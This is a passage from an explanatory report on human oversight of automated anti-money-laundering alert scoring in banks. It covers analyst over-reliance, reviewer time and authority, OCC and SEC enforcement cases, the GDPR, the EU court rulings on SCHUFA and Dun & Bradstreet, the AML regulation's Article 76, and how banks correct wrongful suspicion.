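The rate at which analysts overrule the software is a poor measure of their vigilance. A rate of 1% could mean that they accept the recommendations without thinking, or that the recommendations are very good. To find out which, the bank can add invented cases with wrong recommendations to the queue and count how many the analysts catch. It can also hide the recommendation until an analyst has recorded a decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested similar measures outside banking in *To Trust or to Think* and found that they reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a bank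 may have to defend them against complaints from staff.

### Reviewers without time, information or authority

Time is the easiest of these to calculate. If the 20,780 alerts in the earlier example came in one year, and the bank has 20 analysts who each spend 1,600 hours a year on reviews, they have about 92 minutes per alert. Five analysts would have about 23 minutes to read the payments and the file, check who sent the money and write down their reasons. An analyst with so little time can rarely wait for a loan contract to arrive, and closing the alert or reporting the customer takes less effort than finding out whether the payments are legitimate.

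Reviewers also cannot correct decisions they never see. The OCC's *Consent Order* against Community Federal Savings Bank in New York describes an automated system that sorted the bank's alerts and closed "a very high percentage" of them. Because of deficiencies in its logic, data and methodology, the system closed alerts that should have gone to a reviewer. The order does not state whether the system used machine learning. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. Its spokesperson said repairs were "well underway", according to American Banker's *Sponsor bank for Wise, Crypto.com told to fix AML program*.

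People at Merrill Lynch had evidence that the firm was missing reportable activity, but did not act on it. As described earlier, the firm investigated only groups of alerts that scored at least 20. The *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) from the SEC, the American securities regulator, adds that the firm regularly sampled groups below that threshold, and that some types of low-scoring group would have led to reports more often than groups it did investigate. Alerts in groups that stayed below 20 expired after 13 months without a review. The missed activity involved hundreds of millions of dollars.

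This below-the-line testing worked, but the firm took more than three years to lower the threshold. It then reviewed old cases and filed many reports. Stempel reports that Bank of America, Merrill's parent, said it maintains rigorous practices and continually reviews its systems.

Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance* argues from the later penalty against Bank of America that banks need empowered investigators as well as oversight of their technology. Merrill's case supports the point about empowering investigators more than the one about overseeing technology, because Merrill's own tests had already found the fault. In December 2024, the OCC had listed Bank of America's monitoring models, investigations and staffing among the bank's unsafe or unsound practices.

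The Community Federal order requires enough trained staff with "sufficient authority and resources". Reviewers without authority mainly serve as people to blame, so they should at least be able to reopen an alert, overrule a score and get a written answer from someone senior when they warn about a threshold. A bank could also set a deadline for that answer.

### When EU law requires a human decision

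Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. The prohibition probably doesn't cover an alert that only leads to a review, but it would almost certainly cover closing a customer's account automatically.

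In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for banks to avoid the prohibition by having an employee approve each decision. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the customer could be left without an explanation of the score, because the lender may not know how the agency calculated it and the agency would not have to explain it.

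The ruling concerned credit, but its reasoning could also apply to money-laundering scores. If analysts close almost every account that scores above 90, a court could decide that the score was the real decision. The bank would then need evidence that its analysts examined the cases themselves. The tests with planted cases could provide some of that evidence.

In February 2025, the court ruled in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria on what a customer can learn about such a decision. A company has to explain in understandable terms how it used the person's data, and a complicated formula is not enough. One acceptable way may be to show how different data would have changed the result. SHAP does not do this directly. It attributed 20 points to the builder's cash, but changing the cash would have lowered the score by 30.

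The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation applies from July 2027. Article 76 permits banks to use automated decisions, but requires "meaningful human intervention" when they accept, refuse or drop a customer, carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, or increase or reduce the checks on someone. Customers have a right to an explanation of the decision and a right to challenge it, but the right to an explanation does not cover reports of suspicious activity.

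The article does not define "meaningful". The EU's data-protection authorities adopted guidelines on the GDPR in 2018 that offer a sensible test: the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. An analyst with 23 minutes and a deadline would struggle to meet that test.

Article 76 does not list closing an alert among the decisions that need human intervention, so it seems to allow software to close alerts by itself, as long as this doesn't change the level of checks on the customer. The bank would still have to detect and report suspicious activity. But no customer would have a reason to challenge a wrongly closed alert, so only the bank's own tests or its supervisor would find the error.

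### Reasons a bank can give

Despite the secrecy rules, a bank can tell a customer which facts are missing. It could write to the builder: "We cannot establish where this €50,000 came from. Please send us the loan contract by 1 June." A letter about a high risk score would be less useful because the owner would not know what to do, and a list of SHAP contributions would show launderers which behaviour to change.

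EU rules give consumers an additional right when a bank refuses them a basic payment account. The bank must explain how to complain and state the specific reason in writing, unless stating it would conflict with the rules against money laundering. This right would not help the builder's firm, which is not a consumer.

In the United States, the pressure to explain account closures is partly political. An executive order directs regulators to find banks that restricted customers because of their political or religious beliefs or lawful business activities. According to Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026), regulators are to take remedial action, including fines. Prosecutors have reportedly also demanded the names of customers who may have lost accounts for these reasons, along with the banks' explanations. A bank whose file contains only a score and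 the word "approved" would have little explanation to give them.

### Complaints and corrections

Someone other than the original analyst should handle a complaint. This reviewer should have access to the whole file and the power to unblock the account at once. The reviewer also needs to know whether the decision was based on a score, a rule or an analyst's own suspicion, because each is corrected differently.

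According to interviews with Ukrainian managers, one large state-owned bank had received complaints about the results of its AI systems, mostly about consumer credit rather than money laundering. Customers always notice a refused loan but usually don't learn of an alert or a report. The bank could reverse a wrong decision, sometimes partly by hand.

Even after a bank accepts that a customer is innocent, the suspicion can remain in several places.

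| Where the suspicion remains | What the bank can do |
|---|---|
| The customer's risk rating | Lower it and record why |
| Rules that may raise the same alert again | Save the explanation so that the next analyst can see it |
| Training data | Change the label from 1 to 0 before the next retraining |
| The report at the FIU | Send the new facts, since the bank cannot delete the FIU's copy |
| A commercial watchlist | Ask the supplier to correct the entry |

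The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected, such as a wrong birth date or a payment linked to the wrong customer. This right is harder to apply to a suspicion, because the record may accurately describe what an analyst believed at the time. The bank also has to keep many of these records for years, but it can add the outcome so that anyone who opens the file later also sees the explanation that resolved the suspicion.

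Secrecy can also keep new evidence from reaching the team that filed a report. If the builder finds the loan contract a year later while applying for a mortgage, the employee who receives it may not know about the report. The bank needs a way to pass such documents to that team without telling the employee or the customer why.
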